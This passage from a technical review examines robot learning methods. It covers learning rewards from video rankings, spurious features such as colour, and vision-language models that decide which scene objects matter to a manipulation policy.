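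This matching ignores the order of the frames. If the robot's two frames swap places, the crossed pairing has a transport cost of 0.15 and the total reward is the same. A robot that opens a drawer could therefore score well against a video of someone closing it, if the individual images look alike. The flaw probably did little harm in RAPL's pushing tasks, where the objects start away from the goal, but it matters for longer tasks. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) replaces optimal transport with a score that rises only as the robot goes through the stages of a demonstration in order.

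### Keeping two objects together

All the rankings in the 2023 experiments came from a simulated person with a known reward. The first tests used X-MAGICAL, a simple two-dimensional world in which an agent pushes objects to a goal. In one task, the simulated person wanted the agent and the object to stay out of a forbidden zone. In the other, the simulated person wanted two objects pushed together rather than one at a time.

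The researchers compared RAPL, which learned from 150 ranked triplets, with two other methods. Direct reward prediction trains a network on the same triplets to turn an image into a score. Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) learns from 500 demonstrations how far a task has progressed. RAPL's agents succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding the forbidden zone and 60% at grouping, about as often as agents trained with the true reward. TCC gave high rewards to runs that approached the goal through the forbidden zone.

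The researchers then simulated a Franka arm that had to push two objects together. With RAPL's reward, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, again close to the result with the true reward. None of the alternatives got much above 10% in the same training time. Several of them used the same optimal-transport reward with a different encoder, so RAPL's advantage over those must come from its encoder.

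They also added a cluttered version, in which the arm had to push two rectangular blocks and leave the cubes alone. The objects had various colours, which didn't matter to the simulated person. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time and the alternatives about 10% at most. The table shows how well each reward's ranking of moments within a run matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

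| Method | Grouping | Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, then adapted to the task's images | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| R3M, an encoder trained on everyday videos | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Encoder trained to classify photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 |

RAPL needed few comparisons. In the grouping task, its success rate was about 65% with 100 triplets, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Direct prediction improved with 300 triplets, but the researchers report that RAPL still outperformed it by 75% with half the data.

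That comparison gives RAPL an advantage because its reward also uses ten expert demonstrations, from which it picks the closest match to each run, whereas direct prediction has only the rankings. The baselines didn't include an optimal-transport reward built on the direct predictor's encoder, which would have shown how much the demonstrations contribute.

The policies in these simulations also received the exact positions of the objects instead of images. This is a sensible way to compare rewards because every policy has the same input. But the experiments only test whether the reward depends on the right features. A policy that learns from camera images could still learn to rely on the wrong features, even with a correct reward.

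### A reward for a different body

A person who has ranked videos of one robot may want to use another. In X-MAGICAL, the researchers trained the encoder on videos of a short stick, then used the encoder's reward to train a gripper to avoid the zone and to train a longer stick to group objects. In the arm simulation, they trained the encoder on the Franka and used its reward for a Kuka, an arm of a different make.

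RAPL's reward worked about as well as the true reward in every case, while the alternatives rarely got above zero. The longer stick, which is better suited to keeping objects together, succeeded at grouping about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short one. The reward therefore apparently didn't depend on the look or movements of the original stick. It matched the true reward less closely on the Kuka than on the Franka (0.47 against 0.59).

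Both arms pushed similar objects in the same simulator, so the test shows whether the encoder works on a different robot arm, but not whether it works in different surroundings. An encoder that relied on the colour of the table would have passed, because the table didn't change.

### Twenty rankings from a real person

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (December 2024) tested RAPL on a physical Franka arm with rankings from a real user. They started with policies that could already do three tasks, but not always the way the user wanted. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of crisps by its edges, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

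For each task, the procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing the task.
2. The user ranked videos of the policy's runs 20 times, and these rankings trained the encoder.
3. RAPL's reward generated 200 more rankings without the user.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the generated rankings with direct preference optimization, which makes the actions in preferred runs more probable relative to those in rejected runs.

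The last step doesn't require a simulator, which is useful because crisp bags are hard to simulate. Generating the rankings also saves work, since collecting 200 from a person took about a day per task.

The user then judged each policy in 15 arrangements of the scene. These are the shares of runs they considered good:

| Source of the preferences | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
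|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The user's own rankings | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The paper claims that RAPL uses a fifth as much human data, comparing its 20 rankings with the 100 in the last row. RAPL and the user's own rankings both average 0.67 over the three tasks. With 15 runs per task, each score has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the difference on the fork could be chance. RAPL's advantage over direct prediction is much more convincing when direct prediction uses 20 rankings (0.67 against 0.27 on average), but not when it uses 60 (0.50).

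The last row isn't an upper limit either, because that policy trained on 100 rankings, while RAPL's policy trained on 200 generated ones. A larger set of slightly worse rankings can be as useful as a smaller set of correct ones.

The user graded real cups and forks, a clear advance on the 2023 simulations. But the researchers chose preferences that most people share and didn't report results for different users. They also didn't test the policies with a new cup or background, so the scores don't show which visual features the encoder learned.

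### Spreading ten labels to thousands of clips

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses even fewer judgements, starting with about ten pairs of clips that someone has compared. An existing video model encodes every clip, and optimal transport matches the labelled clips with unlabelled ones. If two unlabelled clips match a labelled pair, they are given the same preference label.

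Suppose the person preferred clip A to clip B, and the matching gives these weights to unlabelled clips C and D:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that C resembles A and D resembles B is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The evidence for the reverse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After scaling, the difference gives C a score of 0.6 out of 1. The system keeps only labels whose scores exceed a threshold, then trains a reward model on them.

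In four simulated arm tasks, each with ten labels supplied by scripts, policies trained this way succeeded 67.6% of the time on average. Policies trained with only the ten labels succeeded 31.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the best alternative and 71.0% for policies trained with the true reward. On a physical Sawyer arm, a person compared 5 pairs of clips for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. The robot lifted the banana in 8 of 10 trials and opened the drawer in 7 of 10, compared with 5 of 10 for each task when it learned from the person's labels alone.

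Unlike RAPL, this method never adapts its encoder to the person. It assumes that clips with similar general features should get the same preference. This is reasonable when good runs lift the banana and bad ones drop it, but riskier when someone cares whether the gripper touches a cup's handle or its rim, because a general video model may produce almost the same features for both clips.

The researchers also changed the lighting, textures and backgrounds of the unlabelled clips in two tasks. Average success stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% without the changes. But the reward model and the policy used simulator measurements instead of images, so the changes could only affect how labels were spread. The changes were also unrelated to which clip was better, which makes them much easier to ignore than a misleading colour.

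Luu, Ton and colleagues replace the person's comparisons with an automatic ranking of clips by how much progress each makes through a demonstration. A clip whose progress rises from 0.3 to 0.5 ranks above one that rises from 0.6 to 0.65, although the second ends further along. They report better results on simulated tasks than ordinary fine-tuning. However, these rankings can only reflect preferences that the demonstrations already show.

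### When colour and preference always agree

Comparisons alone cannot remove a misleading feature that varies with the preferred outcome in every pair. Suppose that in every video of a good grasp the robot holds a red cup by the handle, and in every video of a bad one it holds a blue cup by the rim. Let the distance between two videos be $w_g$ if the grips differ plus $w_c$ if the colours differ. When the person ranks two good videos above a bad one, the probability of that ranking is

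$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_g + w_c)}}$$

As in the ten demonstrations with a red mug, only the sum of the weights affects the fit, so more rankings of the same kind would not help determine the individual weights. If the preferred video shows a red cup held by the handle, a video of a blue cup held by the handle is at distance $w_c$ from it, and a video of a red cup held by the rim is at distance $w_g$. With equal weights, both videos get the same reward, even though only the first shows the grasp the person wants.

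RAPL's cluttered task doesn't test this case. One of the two rectangular blocks was red and the other green, so no single colour identified the blocks to push. The result shows that RAPL can ignore colour when colour is uninformative.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested the harder case with other reward models. Each simulated scene contained a large and a small cube, and the robot had to handle the large one. In the picking task the large cube was always red during training, and in the pushing task it was always blue. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward favoured the right video:

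| Training data | Picking, same colours | Picking, swapped | Pushing, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 83.3% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 87.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Comparisons and reasons, two tasks | 98.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| Comparisons, four tasks | 86.7% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Comparisons and reasons, four tasks | 98.0% | 96.0% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 16.7% means the reward usually followed the colour. In a version that used simulator measurements instead of images, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely improved the models that learned from comparisons alone.

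The successful models used a method called ReCouPLe, which adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction $\psi$, and the method splits the encoded video $\phi$ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

If $\phi$ is (3, 4) and $\psi$ is (1, 0), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Training makes the first part explain the preference. In the version shown in the table, training also pushes the second part to contribute equally to both videos' scores.

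The reason probably isn't enough unless the scenes vary. If the large cube were red in every task, the encoder could place redness along the direction for "larger" and still fit the data. Here the same reason applied to a red cube in one task and a blue one in another, so redness could not fit both. A model trained without reasons can still fit both tasks by learning to prefer red when picking and blue when pushing. The researchers don't report training with reasons on a single task, which would show how much the reasons help without variation between tasks. Their comparisons and reasons were also synthetic, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary users would give reasons this clear.

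A reward model can predict preferences accurately even when it relies on the wrong features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons predicted new comparisons almost as well as those in their training data, but policies that optimized the learned rewards did very poorly under the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion", which it defines as causal confusion that occurs while a robot learns a reward.

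### Less work, but no named feature

Ranking videos should suit people who, like the participants in the DFA pilot, struggle to list the relevant features. Someone who dislikes how a robot grips a cup can put that video last without knowing whether the problem is the rim, the speed or the angle. They don't have to attach markers, learn a list of features or demonstrate anything, although RAPL still needs some examples of good runs.

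Learning from preferences doesn't tell people which features the robot wrongly relies on. In the simulations, RAPL's encoder produced 32 unnamed numbers. If the robot later fails with a blue cup, its owner can't look up whether colour is among them, switch it off as in FLEX, or ask for recoloured training images. They can rank more videos, but unless some of these separate colour from grip, the new rankings will be as ambiguous as the old ones, whereas the sentence "colour doesn't matter" addresses the question directly. A ranking of three videos has six possible outcomes, so it carries at most 2.6 bits of information, and much of that may repeat what earlier rankings revealed.

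Tian and colleagues used attention maps to get a rough idea of what the encoders had learned. They applied the encoder's trained last layer separately at each position in the image, averaged the outputs for that position and displayed the averages as bright or dark patches. RAPL's maps were bright on the objects, the point of contact and the goal. After 150 triplets, the direct predictor's maps emphasized the robot arm and the background. After 300, they had shifted slightly towards the objects. The researchers used this contrast to explain why direct prediction failed, and they found a similar pattern in images of the Kuka arm.

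The maps fit that explanation, but they can't establish it. As with the attention maps in the gaze study, a bright patch on a block could be due to its shape or its colour. Averaging can also hide numbers that affect the distance between videos. If one number at a position is +3 and another is −3, the average is 0 and the patch looks dark. Recolouring the block and measuring the change in reward would test more directly whether colour matters.

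A person could also give an occasional reason alongside their comparisons. In the version with simulator measurements, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues supplied reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. Accuracy on picking with swapped colours was then 78.3%, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task without any reasons.

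## Relevance judged by a model instead of a person

Most of the methods described so far take some of a person's time. But a robot's owner isn't needed to judge that an orange on the counter is irrelevant to putting a carrot on a plate. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can often infer this from a picture and an instruction, so several research groups have tried using them instead of asking the owner.

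### Varying scenes without asking anyone

In February 2023, two groups used image generators to vary a robot's training scenes. In *GenAug*, Chen, Kiami and colleagues (2023) started with 10 demonstrations of each of 10 tabletop tasks, all recorded in one setting. For each demonstration, they generated 100 edited scenes and kept the original actions. The edits changed the background, added distractors, changed an object's colour or material, or replaced it with another kind of object.

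The researchers then checked whether policies chose the right places to pick objects up and put them down. In new surroundings, the edited scenes raised the share of correct choices from 38% to 90%. (The figure in the paper's text is 80%, but its results for the ten tasks average 90%.) With a new object to pick up, the share rose from 10% to 46%.

Chen and colleagues assumed that none of these edits would change the correct action. The assumption was reasonable for a suction gripper that lifts objects from above, but they acknowledge that their method ignores friction and other physical effects of an object's material.

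Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*, automated more of the work with a system called ROSIE. GPT-3 suggested edits, a detector found the part of the image to change, and an image generator redrew it in every frame. The researchers used the results to train RT-1, a policy that had already learned from about 130,000 demonstrations:

| Test | Original images only | With edited images |
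|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can in front of a new background | 33% | 71% |
| Put a crisp bag in a drawer that already contains something | 38% | 55% |
| Pick up a Coke can when there are several | 33% | 37% |

The last test had 27 trials, so that difference amounts to one success. In the drawer test, the original policy tended to stop before doing anything. Yu and colleagues think it had learned to associate an object in the drawer with a finished task, because the drawer was always empty at the start of training runs. Adding objects to the drawer in the training images weakened this association. The researchers chose that edit themselves, so the test doesn't show that software would have found the problem.

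### Editing the camera image while the robot works

Training on edited scenes changes the policy. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, leave the policy alone and edit the images it receives. Their method, BYOVLA, has three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples, and lists the objects and background areas that are irrelevant to the task. Other software outlines them.
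2. The system blurs one listed object at a time, or adds noise to one background area, and measures how far the policy's actions change.
3. If the change reaches a threshold, the system paints the object out of the image. It recolours a background area with random neutral colours until the policy is no longer sensitive to it.

The second step is called the sensitivity probe. In the experiments, only changes in the gripper's position counted, so the measure is an average distance:

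$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t^k - \tilde{a}_t^k\rVert$$

Here $r$ is the region, $a_t^k$ is the movement at step $t$ in the $k$-th sample of the policy's actions, and $\tilde{a}_t^k$ is the corresponding movement after the system has altered the region. $T$ is the number of steps and $K$ the number of samples.

Suppose the policy's next movement is (10, 0, −5) millimetres. If blurring an orange changes it to (10, 3, −1), the distance is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5 mm. If blurring a knife changes it to (10, 1, −5), the distance is 1 mm. The researchers set the threshold for objects at 2 mm, so the system would paint out the orange and leave the knife.

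Unlike DFA's search, the probe doesn't need a demonstration, because it looks for any change in the actions rather than a successful run. It also needs only one altered image per region. But choosing the threshold takes some work. The researchers first calculated a threshold of 5 mm from 60 scenes in an existing dataset, then lowered it to 2 mm after a few trials in their toy kitchen.

### Did the sensitivity probe help?

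Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm with two vision-language-action models. With no distractors, the first model, Octo, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Adding five distractors, including an orange, a towel and a doughnut, lowered its success rate by about 40 percentage points. BYOVLA restored the original rate, but painting out everything GPT-4o had listed, without using the probe, did not.

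The researchers suggest that removing everything made the image less like Octo's training data, which included cluttered kitchens. In one trial, BYOVLA painted out the towel, orange and doughnut, and the robot succeeded. The version without the probe also removed a knife and a cup, and the robot failed.

The probe made little difference with the other model, OpenVLA. Distractors reduced its success rate at putting an eggplant in a pot from 100% to about 60%, and both versions of the method raised it by 20 to 25 points. GPT-4o often failed to list the metal lids on the stove, and the system then didn't test whether OpenVLA was sensitive to them. The 15 trials per version could also have been too few to detect a moderate benefit from the probe.

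Another comparison used GradCAM, which estimates how much each part of an image matters from a model's internal attention. Painting out the irrelevant regions that GradCAM highlighted didn't restore Octo's performance either. This supports measuring changes in the actions directly. *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes a similar check that masks the target, the gripper, the robot's body or the background to test whether regions that receive attention are also necessary for the task.

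### Later methods for removing clutter

Some later methods don't use the probe. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) takes the relevant objects directly from the instruction. For "put spoon on towel", the software keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot, and paints out distractors such as forks and spatulas. In simulation with 18 similar distractors, this raised π0's success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%.

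Much of that gain depended on recognizing the spoon. The software might give a spatula a confidence score of 60% for "spoon" but 90% for "spatula". It subtracts the second score from the first, and the negative result counts against keeping the object. Without this subtraction and a related check, success fell to 65.0%.

The method did worse than the unaided policy at putting a carrot on a plate. Song and colleagues suggest that the policy benefits from some clutter because its training scenes contained many objects. If so, an object irrelevant to the task can still help the policy, which is consistent with the results for Octo.

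*IA-VLA* (2025) identifies another problem with painting objects out. If someone asks for the second bowl from the left and the software removes the other bowls, the instruction no longer makes sense. The robot needs to see the other bowls to find the right one, even though it shouldn't pick them up.

*StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model images from the policy's earlier runs, labelled as successes or failures. The model identifies which sets of objects were present when the policy did best. In a new scene, it chooses the largest of these sets it can find, and the robot moves everything else out of the way before starting the task. With ten earlier runs as examples, this raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points across three real tasks and two policies.

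In simulation, the method removed an average of 3.09 objects for a weak policy and 1.14 for a stronger one, so the number of removals reflected how much clutter affected each policy. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove as few distractors as necessary, without giving it the procedure for comparing sets of objects. In 12 of 25 runs, it removed a cup that the task required. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the full procedure correctly 95% of the time on the real tasks, but the researchers don't report testing it without the procedure.

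Successful runs can also mislead the model. If the examples contained only one run with a particular set of distractors, and that run happened to succeed, the model classed the distractors as harmless, even though the policy succeeded only 21% of the time with them. The model also consistently classed a grey bin as relevant to the task. The bin was there only to hold the removed objects, but it was present in every example.

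A system can also query the model again after a failure. In *LENS*, GPT-4o chose which objects a controller should take into account when a real arm pushed a plastic letter through clutter. The arm succeeded in 80% of trials within three rounds, but many of those successes came only after GPT-4o had revised its list. Its first list was therefore often inadequate, although this controller calculates its movements from a physics model instead of learning them from demonstrations.

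*DTP* (2026) leaves the input image unchanged and removes its distracting parts inside the model. For every model tested, more attention to irrelevant regions correlated with a lower success rate, but this doesn't show that the attention caused the failures.

### What one sentence can fix

An August 2026 study compared corrections from people with corrections from a model. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, first classified the failures of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. One annotator assigned each failing instruction to one of four categories:

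| Category | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Told to take the middle bowl in a row, it takes the one in the middle of the image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Told to take the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches for the right object but not far enough | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It completes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

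The researchers then wrote corrections for tasks with execution misalignment. After watching a failed run, they wrote a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converted it into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system added the resulting movement to the policy's own:

$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's action and $\delta_t$ is the correction, which is zero outside the time window. The word "more" means 50% to 80% of the largest movement the controller allows in one step. If GPT-5 mini chooses 60%, the extra downward movement builds up to that level after the first second and returns to zero by the end of the next. The policy then continues on its own. Its parameters never change, and the system reuses the same sentence whenever it attempts that task.

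| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 familiar tasks, simulated | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| 90 new tasks, simulated | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Real arm, familiar object (two conditions) | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
| Real arm, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt or stacking boxes | 0 of 30 for each | 0 of 30 for each |

The simulated results probably overstate the benefit. The researchers applied the corrections only to runs that had already failed, and did not test whether the policy would have succeeded by trying again without them. When they applied one correction to all 50 runs of a microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successful runs to fail.

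The real-arm results are stronger because the correction applied to every trial. The researchers had moved the robot's base, so the arm missed the object in much the same way each time. One sentence, written in 40 to 80 seconds, compensated for this over ten trials. Such a correction couldn't help with the shirt or the boxes, where the policy completed at most one step of the task.

GPT-5 mini also tried to write corrections from the same videos, but rescued none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people contribute a sense of how large an error was and when it happened. However, the people in this study were the researchers, who knew how the system worked and sometimes revised a correction after it failed. They also tested only one small model, with a simple prompt. They doubt that a stronger model would close the gap, and cite a test in which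 GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and misjudged heights and timing even when it seemed to understand the task, though that test didn't involve writing corrections.

These corrections could not fix most of the failures in this study. For both policies, 72% of the failing instructions were cases of task misunderstanding or perception failure. With the middle bowl, the policy relied on the wrong feature, using position in the image when the instruction referred to position in the row. A person could say "the other bowl", but the system can only add a movement in some direction at some time. Even a successful correction doesn't change the policy's features, so if the base moves again, someone has to write another correction.

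### What the policy depends on and what it should depend on

These methods address two different questions: what a policy depends on and what it should depend on. Anyone who can run the policy on altered images can measure the first, but the answer to the second comes from what the owner wants. If an orange changes the policy's movements by 5 mm, that is a problem when the task is to fetch a carrot but reassuring when the task is to fetch an orange.

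Blurring a cup shows that something about the cup matters to the policy, but not whether it is the colour, shape or material. If the policy reacts to any orange object and there are two on the table, blurring one may change nothing. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the influence of each region by masking it, then calculate how much of the total influence comes from task-irrelevant features. They report that this score predicts how well policies generalize. But a person or a model must first decide which features are irrelevant.

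General knowledge is enough to judge whether a feature is relevant when the owner's preferences are ordinary. This was the case for all of Hancock and colleagues' distractors, because hardly anyone would want a doughnut to affect how a robot moves a carrot.

The probe is not enough when owners disagree about what counts as a mug. Suppose a ceramic mug and a glass vessel with a handle are on the table, and the owner says "bring me a mug". The probe may show that the glass vessel strongly affects the policy's movements. That influence is appropriate if the owner would accept either, but if the owner considers the glass vessel a cup, it is a distractor and the system should paint it out. As in the earlier glass-mug example, the image and the words don't show which owner is speaking.

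If 95% of people would call the vessel a mug, a model that calls it a mug will be wrong every time for the other 5% of owners. Language-guided abstraction has the same limit. GenAug could do more lasting harm because it changed the materials of objects, sometimes to glass, while keeping the action the same. Training on those edited scenes would teach the robot to fetch this owner the glass vessel.

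Asking the model again after a failure, as *LENS* does, wouldn't help. LENS detects failures from timeouts and error codes, and a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong vessel produces neither. StageCraft would have a better chance if the owner labelled the runs. The owner would mark a run as a failure whenever the robot brought the glass vessel, without having to explain why. The best results would then come from scenes without that vessel, and the robot would learn to move it away. But if an automatic check counted any mug as a success, the labels wouldn't reflect the owner's preference.

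People's judgements are also unreliable. In the DFA study, participants rejected only 79% of the counterfactuals that broke the instruction. A model might well do better on instructions as explicit as that study's. It could also apply an unusual preference if the owner stated it, for example by adding "glass ones don't count" to the request, but the owner would first have to realize that this needed saying.
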